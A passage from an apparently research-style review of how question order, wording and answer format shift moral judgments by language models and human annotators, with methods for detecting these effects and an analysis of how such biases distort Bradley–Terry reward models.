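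The commercial models were not immune, however. On the robbery dilemma, apparent support among US models rose from 40% to 98%.

### Point of view and answer format

Real dilemmas are usually longer and messier than these. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judge who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They compared how often each change to the post or instructions altered the models' judgments with the noise floor, which is how often judgments change when the question stays the same.

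| Change | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| None (noise floor) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as an added irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues, such as "most people say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, free-form advice | 55.0% |

The noise floor counts any disagreement among three runs, so it somewhat overstates how often a single repeat would differ. Small edits may therefore have had a real effect, but only a slight one.

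It is less clear that point of view caused the 24.3%, because the original posts were already in the first person. Rewriting them in the first person without the forum's vocabulary, and ending with "Am I at fault?", changed 21.3% of verdicts, while rewriting them in the third person changed 27.3%. Most of the effect may therefore come from removing the forum's language and conventions, with the change of narrator adding about six points.

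The effects of answer format are also hard to compare with the rest. For that part, van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled equally from four types of verdict, although more than half of all verdicts blamed only the other person, and those were by far the most stable. The equal sampling probably inflated the last three figures. In the free-form condition, another model had to translate the advice into a verdict, and human annotators doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time. Still, moving identical instructions to a different part of the prompt changed about a fifth of verdicts, though it should have had no effect.

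The form of the question can also determine whether a model gives a verdict. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" in the trolley problem, and it said yes 14% of the time, compared with 99% when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Permissibility is a weaker claim, but describing the case in full instead of mentioning it by name also raised the figure to 100%. Under the original wording, 69% of GPT-4o's answers were refusals or took no clear side, so a pipeline that discarded those answers or counted them as "no" would misread the model. The same prompt had produced a yes 30% of the time nine days earlier with the same model version, so even repeating a question exactly doesn't give a fixed baseline.

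Simple paraphrases usually matter less. In Madur (2026), *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten paraphrased dilemmas. With only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement could be considerably lower, but the result fits the small effect of surface edits on the Reddit posts.

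Paraphrasing doesn't affect all answers equally. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between honesty and deception in dilemmas where honesty had a downside. Rewording the dilemma or swapping the options flipped deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. Averaging over many wordings would then favor honesty as well as remove noise.

Rewording also causes errors on questions with known answers. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, and found that a model could have high average accuracy yet answer every version correctly in almost no cases. That standard is very strict, since a single case could have more than 54 yes-or-no versions. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each version right would get all 54 right only about 6%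 of the time.

### Are models more sensitive than people?

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tests whether models' moral preferences are transitive, acknowledges that nobody has settled this. Comparing the percentages above with those from human experiments doesn't help much, because the items, formats and measures all differ. A fair comparison would need to give models and people the same items.

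Some studies suggest that models are more sensitive than people to order and wording. Huang cites 2025 work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found that models' yes-no bias on moral questions far exceeded people's sensitivity to framing. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), question order substantially changed probability estimates by GPT-4o and another model, while median human estimates on the same task were identical in both orders.

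*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports similar order effects in a survey experiment on affordable housing. The order of questions about nearby and distant housing changed the overall effect of proximity by as much as 0.90 in one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Another of the study's proximity estimates, a parameter called θ, shifted by 0.10 to 0.37 in four open models, compared with 0.04 in people. But the human estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.24, and the study didn't directly test the difference between models and people, so these results don't establish that all four models were more order-sensitive than people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) instead examines whether models' order effects obey a constraint from human survey research.

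Models and people may also be influenced by different details of a dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. They varied the dilemmas by making the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the decision-maker's family. Explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties had the largest effect, raising the share who would break the rule by 12 percentage points, compared with 11 for suffering and 8 for explicit benefits.

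These changes are not strictly framing effects, because a family tie may well be morally relevant. But the results show that a model can match people's average verdicts and still respond differently when the details change. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human majority on 65% of the basic dilemmas and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%, yet OpenHermes's judgments shifted more like people's for two of the three changes. With only 20 dilemmas, comparisons between individual models are rough.

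### Newer models and reasoning

The small, old models in these studies tend to do worst, but the large models do not improve steadily with each release. Norman and colleagues found a median position bias of about 3 points among the ten judges they classed as frontier or recent open models, and 5 points among the other eleven. Yet GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o, which was almost two years older. Elkins and Chun measured how far apparent support moved across four phrasings, two of which changed more than the word "not". It moved 18 points for GPT-5.1 and 37 for its successor, GPT-5.2. In Huang's data, which include Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, every configuration of every model showed at least one bias distinguishable from zero.

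Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, reduces some of these effects. In Elkins and Chun's test, it lowered Grok 4.1's range from 47 points to 20. In Huang's test, it moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-no bias 0.70 closer to zero and roughly halved GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirming. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost nearly all of its position bias but kept its preference for one of the words. Opus 5, also with maximum reasoning, came closest to being unbiased.

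Other results for reasoning models are less encouraging. On van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit dilemmas, o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B changed 19% of their verdicts, not far below the rates for ordinary models given different structured formats. Himmelreich found that OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were steady on the trolley problem but not on the footbridge case. Under the original wording, o3-mini mostly refused to answer and approved of pushing the man 2% of the time. When the prompt described the case in full, it approved 71% of the time. Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models would have a position bias below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

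Part of the disagreement may arise because turning on reasoning doesn't always make a model reason. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, when set to low effort, produced no reasoning on more than 96% of calls. Studies that compare a light reasoning mode with no reasoning may therefore be testing nearly the same condition twice. Reasoning can also change models' verdicts as well as their stability. Yuan and colleagues found that it made models more likely to recommend honesty, whereas earlier research suggests that people become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

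### From cases to principles

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether case order changes the principles people state, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with models.

Madur's study comes closest, because it asked for a principle and a choice of ethical framework alongside each verdict. Turning reasoning on changed the chosen framework in 9–19% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the verdict in only 1–9%. Models chose from six frameworks but only two verdicts, and the framework also varied between identical runs in 4–22% of scenarios, so these results don't establish that models' principles are less stable than their verdicts. Each scenario was also a separate request, so the study didn't test the effect of order.

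The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could present Push and Switch in either order within one conversation, then ask the model whether it accepts the Doctrine of Double Effect. As a baseline, the researcher could ask about the doctrine in other conversations without presenting any cases first. The carryover results give some reason to expect an effect, since the model's own verdicts would still be in its input when it answered the question about the doctrine. But the doctrine is so widely discussed that a model might give much the same answer whatever came before.

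## How to detect order and wording effects

To detect an order or wording effect, a developer has to ask the same question in two versions and compare the answers. The answers can differ for other reasons, because people and models often change their answers even when the question stays the same. A good test therefore also repeats the identical question to measure how much the answers vary.

### Four tests in order of cost

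The easiest test is to swap the order of the two responses. A developer can run an LLM judge on each pair twice, once in each order. With human annotators, the developer can show each response first to a random half of them, which requires no extra judgments. If the response shown first wins much more or less than half the time, the judges have a position bias. An average near half doesn't rule one out, since opposite biases on different items can cancel out.

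It therefore helps to look at which individual verdicts change after a swap. A judge who guesses on close calls will pick the response shown first both times about as often as the one shown second both times, whereas a biased judge will mostly favor one position. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, has a strong bias toward the second of two news summaries. A swap does not detect the influence of earlier cases or of wording. It also does not separate the effect of position from that of label, because the first response is usually marked A. To separate them, a developer has to swap the labels independently of the order.

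The next test is to shuffle the cases separately for each respondent, record the order, and fit a regression:

answer = case + respondent + β × position + γ × (severity of previous case) + error

The first two terms account for how bad each case is and how harsh each respondent is. β measures drift over the batch, and γ measures carryover from the previous case. A developer can estimate the previous case's severity by averaging the ratings other respondents gave it. This is safer than using the respondent's own previous answer, which also reflects their mood that day. The test needs no extra labels, but it only works if each respondent sees the cases in a different order, which they did not in the 2024 tweet study.

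The regression can miss effects between particular cases. When 50 cases are shown in random order, only about one respondent in 50 sees Switch immediately after Push. If Push makes people harsher on Switch but most other pairs of cases don't influence each other, γ could be close to zero. A developer can test a suspected pair by showing both cases to two groups, in opposite orders.

A third test splits respondents between two wordings. This takes more resources, because someone has to write a second wording that means the same thing and each wording gets only half the respondents. The difference between the groups' averages is the net framing effect, so the test misses changes that cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues report results that illustrate this problem for three pairs of equivalent requests in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100.

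| Subject of the two requests | Mean harm, first wording | Mean harm, second wording | Annotators whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Showing each wording to a different group of annotators would probably have detected the difference on the reactor requests but missed the changes on the app requests, where nearly as many annotators changed their ratings a lot. Without having annotators rate identical requests twice, we can't tell how many of those changes the wording caused.

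The most expensive test is to bring the same people back and repeat some items. Exact repeats measure how much answers vary when the item stays the same, and repeats with a new order or wording show which people change their answers. Exact repeats can't detect a stable bias, since a judge who always favors the first option will favor it again. People may also repeat answers they remember.

A quicker version asks question A, then B, then A again in one sitting. *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) describes an experiment of this kind with 325 participants and 12 sets of issues. According to *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025), some people change their answer to A in such experiments and others repeat it. To attribute the changes to B, we would need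 to know how often people change their answer when asked A twice in a row. Busemeyer and colleagues say there is very little evidence for the common assumption that they never do.

### The noise floor

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong provide the clearest estimate of the noise floor for moral judgments. They asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them again six to eight days later. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so a change of order can't explain the changes in their answers. After another week, they asked 241 of the same people a third time.

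| | Round 1 to round 2 | Round 2 to round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings that changed at all | 49% | 43% |
| Ratings that crossed the midpoint | 14% | 12% |
| Correlation between rounds | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Most people whose ratings crossed the midpoint did more than waver around it. Between the first two rounds, these ratings moved by an average of 3.6 points on a seven-point scale. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma.

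Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that participants had changed their minds for good reasons. People who changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, whereas a considered change should last. About 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, but they accounted for only about 17% of the changed ratings.

If a developer had reversed the order of the dilemmas in the second round and 14% of ratings had crossed the midpoint, that would not be evidence of an order effect, because the same share crossed without any reversal. If 30% had crossed, order would be a plausible cause of the extra 16 points. The safest design gives half of the returning respondents the old order and half a new one, then compares how often each group changes its answers. A noise floor from another study is a poor substitute, because the floor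 can more than double from one dilemma to the next.

Noise matters less in experiments that compare the average answers of two random groups, such as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's. If nothing else has changed, noise moves about as many answers from yes to no as from no to yes, so it barely affects the averages, and significance tests allow for what remains. But noise makes real effects look smaller. If 10% of answers flip at random, a true difference of 20 points between the groups will look like 16.

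*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) is a second source, and it is closer to the comparisons that developers collect. It asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of its two studies, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the analysis included 52 people. Six of the comparisons appeared repeatedly, with the patients randomly switching sides and the features in a different order.

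Participants departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on the three recurring comparisons where almost everyone agreed, and 12–14% of the time on the three that divided participants. These figures are not directly comparable to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's, which compare one answer with the next. Two random answers from the same person to one of the divisive comparisons would differ about 20% of the time. Some of that 20% could be position bias, because the sides and features also moved around.

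Close calls seem to explain this instability better than haste does. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and found that people were less stable when the two patients had similar scores under the model. Participants gave their usual answer about as often when they took at least nine seconds (92%) as they did overall (93%), and on the divisive comparisons their unusual answers took longer than their usual ones. A developer should therefore measure the noise floor on difficult items, which are presumably also the ones that order and wording influence most.

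Two reward models trained on different case orders can disagree even if order has no effect, so their disagreement needs to be compared with a baseline. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices in each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of different people. When the researchers replaced the answers with those of a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule perfectly, agreement between sessions was still only 89%. Limited data therefore accounts for about 11 points of disagreement, and people's inconsistency probably accounts for most of the other nine.

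### How many answers a test needs

A rough formula gives the number of independent answers that each version of a question needs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of yes answers to each version. With n answers per version, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of Double Effect after one order and 46% after the other. The sum in square brackets is 0.484 and the squared difference is 0.0256, so n is about 150 per order. For the tweet study, where hate speech labels dropped 2.8 points from a starting rate of 30%, the same calculation gives about 4,000 independent labels at each position. This number is much larger because the difference is about a sixth as large, and n grows with the inverse square of the difference.

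| Difference to detect | Answers needed per version |
| --- | --- |
| Pooled framing effect: 60% and 40% | 95 |
| Endorsement of the doctrine in 2012: 62% and 46% | 150 |
| Framing effect corrected for publication bias: 54% and 46% | 610 |
| Changed verdicts with a new order and with the same order: 20% and 14% | 610 |
| Endorsement of the doctrine, if the true effect is 6 points: 62% and 56% | 1,050 |
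| Drift in hate speech labels: 30% and 27.2% | 4,100 |

The question about stated principles is still open because the replication was too small to settle it. Detecting even the largest effect that fits both the 2012 study and the failed replication would take about 2,100 philosophers (fifth row), more than four times as many as the replication had.

The drift test needs only about 4,000 labels per position if the labels are independent. If 15 annotators label the same tweet at the same position and a third of the variation in labels comes from differences between tweets, the 15 labels contain about as much information as three independent ones, and the test would need about 23,000 labels per position. Shuffling the tweets separately for each annotator mostly avoids this problem. A regression over all 50 positions could detect a steady decline with about 470 annotators, whereas comparing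 only the first and fiftieth tweets would take about 4,000 to detect a decline of the same size.

### The QQ equality

The QQ equality is a more specialized test, for pairs of yes-or-no questions. QQ stands for "quantum question", because Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, derived it from the mathematics of quantum theory. It predicts that the two answers will disagree equally often in both orders:

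P(A yes, B no) + P(A no, B yes) = P(B yes, A no) + P(B no, A yes)

The left side is for people who answer A first, and the right side for people who answer B first.

Wang and Busemeyer's main example is a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When Clinton came first, 50% said yes about Clinton and 60% about Gore. When Gore came first, 57% said yes about Clinton and 68% about Gore. The table shows the combinations of answers among people who answered yes or no to both questions.

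| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |

The share of people whose two answers disagreed was 0.221 in one order and 0.225 in the other, although order had moved the individual ratings by seven or eight points. With about 440 people per order, the margin of error on this comparison is about 5.5 points, so a single poll is a weak test of whether the shares are equal. Stronger support comes from 70 surveys that Wang and colleagues analyzed in 2014. Inside Science's *Quantum Math Could Explain Irrational Reasoning* (2014) reports that the shares were equal whenever the two questions were asked back to back.

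In Wang and Busemeyer's model, a person's beliefs are like an arrow, and answering a question turns the arrow toward the chosen answer, so the next question starts from a different direction. The geometry of the model guarantees the equality. Wang does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer, and the equality can also hold without a quantum model. Suppose that 50% of people would say yes to A if asked it first, and 70% would say yes to B if asked it first. Suppose also that half of people repeat their first answer, while the rest answer each question independently. The two answers then disagree 25% of the time in both orders, as the equality requires. But the share saying yes to A rises from 50% to 60% when A comes second, and the share saying yes to B falls from 70% to 60% when B comes second.

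The equality can therefore hold exactly even when order effects are large, so it can't be used to show that they are absent. A violation may mean that carryover is stronger in one order than in the other, or that something besides the previous answer changed between the questions. In a 1999 poll about whether two disgraced baseball players should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, the pollsters gave background about each player before asking about him. Disagreement between the two answers was 34% in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer's model predicts this violation, because the second question came with new information.

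Trolley cases probably violate the equality. In Lanteri and colleagues' 2008 study, judging the footbridge case first lowered acceptance of diverting the trolley by 16 points, while acceptance of pushing barely changed with the order. If everyone who accepts pushing also accepts diverting, the share who judge the two cases differently must also fall by 16 points. The second dilemma also introduces new information, as in the baseball poll.

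The July 2026 audit *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, using 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old surveys. For each pair, the audit recorded the probability of each answer to the first question, then placed each answer in the conversation in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. The equality failed by more than two percentage points for 13 pairs and held for five.

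The audit itself advises against reading much into these results because the model's answers were *saturated*. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. A poll combines many people with different views, but a nearly certain model behaves more like a single respondent. Its two answers either almost always disagree or almost never do, so one flipped answer can decide whether the equality holds. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent helped little, since seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still saturated.

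Swapping the answer labels also changed whether the equality held for four of the thirteen pairs that used the letters A and B. In one pair from a 1997 survey, disagreement was 56 points lower in the first order with one labeling and 92 points higher with the other. Averaging the two gives a difference of 18 points, which matches neither result. In another pair, the model said yes to both questions 39% of the time in one order and never in the other. Its two answers always matched in both orders, so it satisfied the equality perfectly despite a 39-point order effect on each question.

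The audit tested only one model, but its recommendations seem sensible for any study that treats a model's probabilities as if they were survey results. Researchers should first check that the probabilities are not all close to 0 or 1, and they should test both ways of assigning the labels.

### Consistent answers can still be biased

Another way to check a set of judgments is to test whether they fit a ranking. A judge who thinks A is worse than B and B is worse than C should also think A is worse than C. This property is called *transitivity*, and without it no list from worst to least bad can match all the judge's choices.

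The November 2026 study *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested it in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without reasoning. The models chose which of two wrongs was worse, such as a physical harm or an act of disloyalty. The study used seven kinds of wrong, which form 21 pairs. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, which makes 60 sets of choices across the five models.

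In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's favored option in every pair. The study treats this as weak structure, but random choices between pairs of seven items would produce such a ranking only about once in 400 sets. However, only eight sets had a ranking in which the model favored the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability in every pair.

Reversing which wrong came first also changed the ranking, or changed which choices violated transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons (87%). One flipped choice between two nearly tied wrongs is enough to count as a change, but some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm moved from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

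A transitivity test alone can't detect this kind of bias. Suppose a judge compares pairs of wrongs and always picks the one shown first, and the developer shows each pair in alphabetical order. The judge's choices will form a perfect alphabetical ranking. If the developer reverses every pair, the choices will form an equally perfect ranking in reverse. A judge who always prefers the longer response will also pass the test. The test can show that no single ranking fits a judge's choices, but passing it doesn't show that the ranking reflects anything morally relevant.

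When the study averaged each model's choices over all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models produced a ranking, and these four rankings were very similar. The study calls this an artifact because the averaged rankings did not match the individual sets. This objection seems right for averaging over severity levels, which combines judgments of different acts. It is less convincing for averaging over the two orders, which is a standard way to cancel position bias and may reveal a preference that the bias had hidden. Averaging over the two orders separately at each severity level would help show whether the rankings reflect such a preference or are an artifact.

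### Noise, or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using consistency tests to decide which responses belong in the training data at all. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | What it is | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | An answer with no opinion behind it | Very different ratings of the same routine content | Exclude it or give it less weight |
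| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ratings that change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A product of misreading or a flawed task | High ratings for obviously broken responses | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real opinion, though it may be weak | Similar answers over time and across wordings | Use it for training |

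They propose four measures to tell these apart. The first three are the shares of items on which an annotator's answer stays the same when the question is repeated later, when it is reworded, and when its options are reordered. On a 100-point scale, answers within about 15 points count as the same. The fourth is the correlation between an annotator's answers to different items about the same value. None of these measures can detect when annotators understand the question differently from one another. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean supportive may both answer consistently.

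The measures for wording and order also need a noise floor, which exact repeats can provide. An annotator who gives the same answer to an exact repeat only 80% of the time will probably be no more consistent when the wording changes, so the relevant measure is how far the score for wording falls below the score for exact repeats. The meaning of a low score is also debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to order may be a sign of low effort, but the order of trolley cases affected philosophers just as much when they were told to reflect.

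Ghafouri and colleagues applied the scheme to PRISM and found 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They assigned these labels by reading the exchanges, and the type of content was one of their criteria, which helps explain why every inconsistency about a greeting or similar small talk counted as a non-attitude.

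Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out highly inconsistent PluriHarms annotators flipped the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This result also needs a baseline, because removing the same number of annotators at random would flip some close majorities too. They say that filtering raises the average harm rating by 13 points, but this is the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

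It is unclear whether such a filter removes noise or people with a particular view. Contradictory answers contain little information, which suggests that it removes noise. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the filter does not seem to disproportionately remove any obvious group. But the annotators it removes are more permissive on average, and permissiveness is the kind of view about values that the developer was trying to measure.

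Consistency also depends on how hard someone finds the question. In the kidney study, people were least stable when they gave the two patients similar priority. A consistency filter would therefore tend to keep people with strong views and drop people who see merit on both sides. It might also drop many people. Only five of the 52 participants in the kidney study were perfectly stable on the recurring comparisons, and 54% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants crossed the midpoint on at least one of six dilemmas within a week.

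How the ratings change after filtering would provide some evidence of whether the filter removed noise or permissive people. Random answers pull averages toward the middle of the scale, so removing them should raise the ratings of harmful prompts and lower those of harmless ones, while removing permissive people should raise both. Asking the excluded annotators the same questions several more times and averaging each person's answers would be a more direct test. If their averages separate harmful prompts from harmless ones but stay lower than other people's, these annotators hold a permissive view and express it noisily, and the filter has removed that view from the data.

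## What order and wording do to reward models

A reward model is trained to reproduce its labels, including any errors that order and wording introduce. Errors that consistently favor the same responses carry over into the model's scores, while errors that favor a response as often as they count against it mostly make the scores less precise.

### The Bradley–Terry model with a position term

Position bias is the easiest of these errors to write down. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, credit a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver with the standard formula, which adds a single number b to the Bradley–Terry model:

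P(first response chosen) = sigmoid(r(first) − r(second) + b)

A positive b means the judge favors the response shown first. With b = 0.5, a judge picks the first of two equally good responses 62% of the time. Some current LLM judges are at least this biased. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.4, so an unbiased judge would pick A 59.9% of the time. The table shows the results a developer would get by fitting the ordinary model, which has no b.

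| How often A is shown first | A's share of wins | Fitted gap (true gap 0.40) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 71.1% | 0.90 |
| Half the time | 59.3% | 0.38 |
| Never | 47.5% | −0.10 |

If B is always first, the learned preference reverses. A developer could cause this by always listing an old model's response first when comparing it with a new model's. In this example, A must be first at least 11% of the time for the fitted gap to have the right sign.

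When positions are balanced, the fitted reward gap between two responses has the right sign but is slightly too small. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that when the responses are close in quality, the fitted gap is about 1 − D² times the true one. D is the difference between how often the judge picks the first and the second of two equally good responses. Here D is 0.24, so the gap shrinks by 6%. For a judge who picks the first response 90% of the time, it shrinks by 64%. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts has the same effect. Liu and colleagues also point out that positions must be balanced within each comparison and for each judge. Equal totals across the dataset don't guarantee this, because A could always be first on one prompt and always second on another.

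Judges differ in their position bias, so pooling several judges mixes gaps that have shrunk by different amounts. This can change the ranking of responses, which would stay the same if every gap shrank by the same proportion. Liu and colleagues found that strongly biased judges look insensitive to quality when judges are pooled this way. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs. Adding a position term for each judge reduced the prediction error on new verdicts (log loss) by 14–23% on four datasets. On one of these, it also moved GPT-4 above an early Claude model, matching the ranking from human votes. These datasets are used to rank chatbots, not to train reward models, but both tasks use the same formula.

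A developer can estimate b only if the order of responses varies in the right way. If B is always first and wins 52.5% of the time, B might be slightly better, or it might be worse and benefit from being first. Cai and colleagues show that presenting some pairs in both orders is enough to separate the two explanations, provided the comparisons connect all the responses. A cycle also works. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, adding the three log-odds of choosing the first response cancels the differences in quality and leaves 3b. Most preference datasets show each pair only once, so the estimate would have to rely on similar responses having appeared in both positions.

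### Shifts that balancing does not remove

Swapping two responses reverses which one benefits from position bias. It does nothing about a shift tied to what the responses say. Suppose the instructions to annotators emphasize avoiding harm, and this wording favors cautious answers:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + c × (x(A) − x(B)))

Here x is 1 for a cautious response and 0 for any other, and c is how much the wording favors caution. Suppose A is better by 0.4, B is the cautious response, and c is 0.5. Then A wins 47.5% of the time whether it comes first or second. The fitted gap is −0.1 in both orders, so averaging them also gives −0.1.

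The comparisons alone can't reveal this error. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that all the predicted probabilities stay the same if you add any amount to the quality of every response with the feature and subtract the same amount from c. In 48 sets of real LLM verdicts, where the feature was elaborate writing, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how much of the scores came from quality and how much from bias. With five judges that favored elaborate answers, taking a majority vote over both orders recovered 61% of the best answers, the same share as when the bias was ignored.

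Xu and colleagues could estimate c once they had the same content written both tersely and elaborately. Similarly, a developer can test the effect of a question's wording by asking about the same pair in two wordings. This shows how much the judgments differ, but not which wording is right. Position bias is easier to deal with because a judge who ignores position provides a neutral baseline. Two wordings have no such baseline unless the developer has an independent reason to prefer one.

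Correcting for a suspected bias can also remove information about real quality. When Xu and colleagues corrected for length on a set of news summaries, the share of the best summaries they recovered fell from 52% to 43%, because people had been right to rate the longer summaries higher.

Counterbalancing the order of cases may also fail to remove carryover between them. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, the average ratings of Push and Switch differed by 2.3 points when each case came first. Averaged over both orders, the gap was about 1.65 points, because each case's rating moved toward the other's when it came second. If the first ratings are the right ones, counterbalancing would understate the gap by more than a quarter.

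Pooling answers to different wordings can reverse a preference. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) studies the similar problem of fitting one Bradley–Terry model to people with different preferences, and its example also applies to wordings. Suppose 70% of labels come from a wording under which A leads by 1, and 30% from a wording under which B leads by 3. On average B leads by 0.2, but A wins 52.6% of the comparisons, so the fitted score favors A. The Bradley–Terry model gives little extra weight to strong preferences because a probability can't go above 100%.

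Aouad and colleagues propose a method that recovers the correct average ranking if preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. In a simulation, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But it would not help with these two wordings, which are not symmetric, because it also ranks whichever response wins most often higher.

### Random and systematic label error

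Suppose each label has an independent chance ε of being flipped, because an annotator clicked the wrong button or wasn't paying attention. If p is the share of wins A should have, its observed share is:

ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

With ε = 12%, A's share in the running example falls from 59.9% to 57.5%. As long as ε is below 50%, random flips pull every share toward 50% but never past it, so a large enough dataset still gives the right winner.

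A systematic error of the same size can do much more damage. Always showing B first also changes only about 12% of the labels (A's share falls from 59.9% to 47.5%), but nearly all of these changes favor B, so B wins most comparisons. More data then makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for A's share is about 38% to 57%, so either response could be better. With 10,000, it is about 46.5% to 48.5%, so B appears to be better.

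Liu and colleagues' simulations show the same thing on a larger scale. They generated verdicts from judges with position, length and family biases (a family bias favors responses from the judge's own model family) and fitted a model that ignored all three. The model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000.

Errors that annotators share also make a dataset less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The 0.1 is an assumption, as nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels. The correlation doesn't change the size of a systematic shift, but a developer who ignores it will be too confident in the result.

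Developers who know the flip rate can correct for random errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss on the labels as recorded − ε × loss on the labels reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 50% the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. The correction also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues is unrealistic, since people disagree more about ambiguous prompts. The correction doesn't help with a bias that always favors one kind of response, either.

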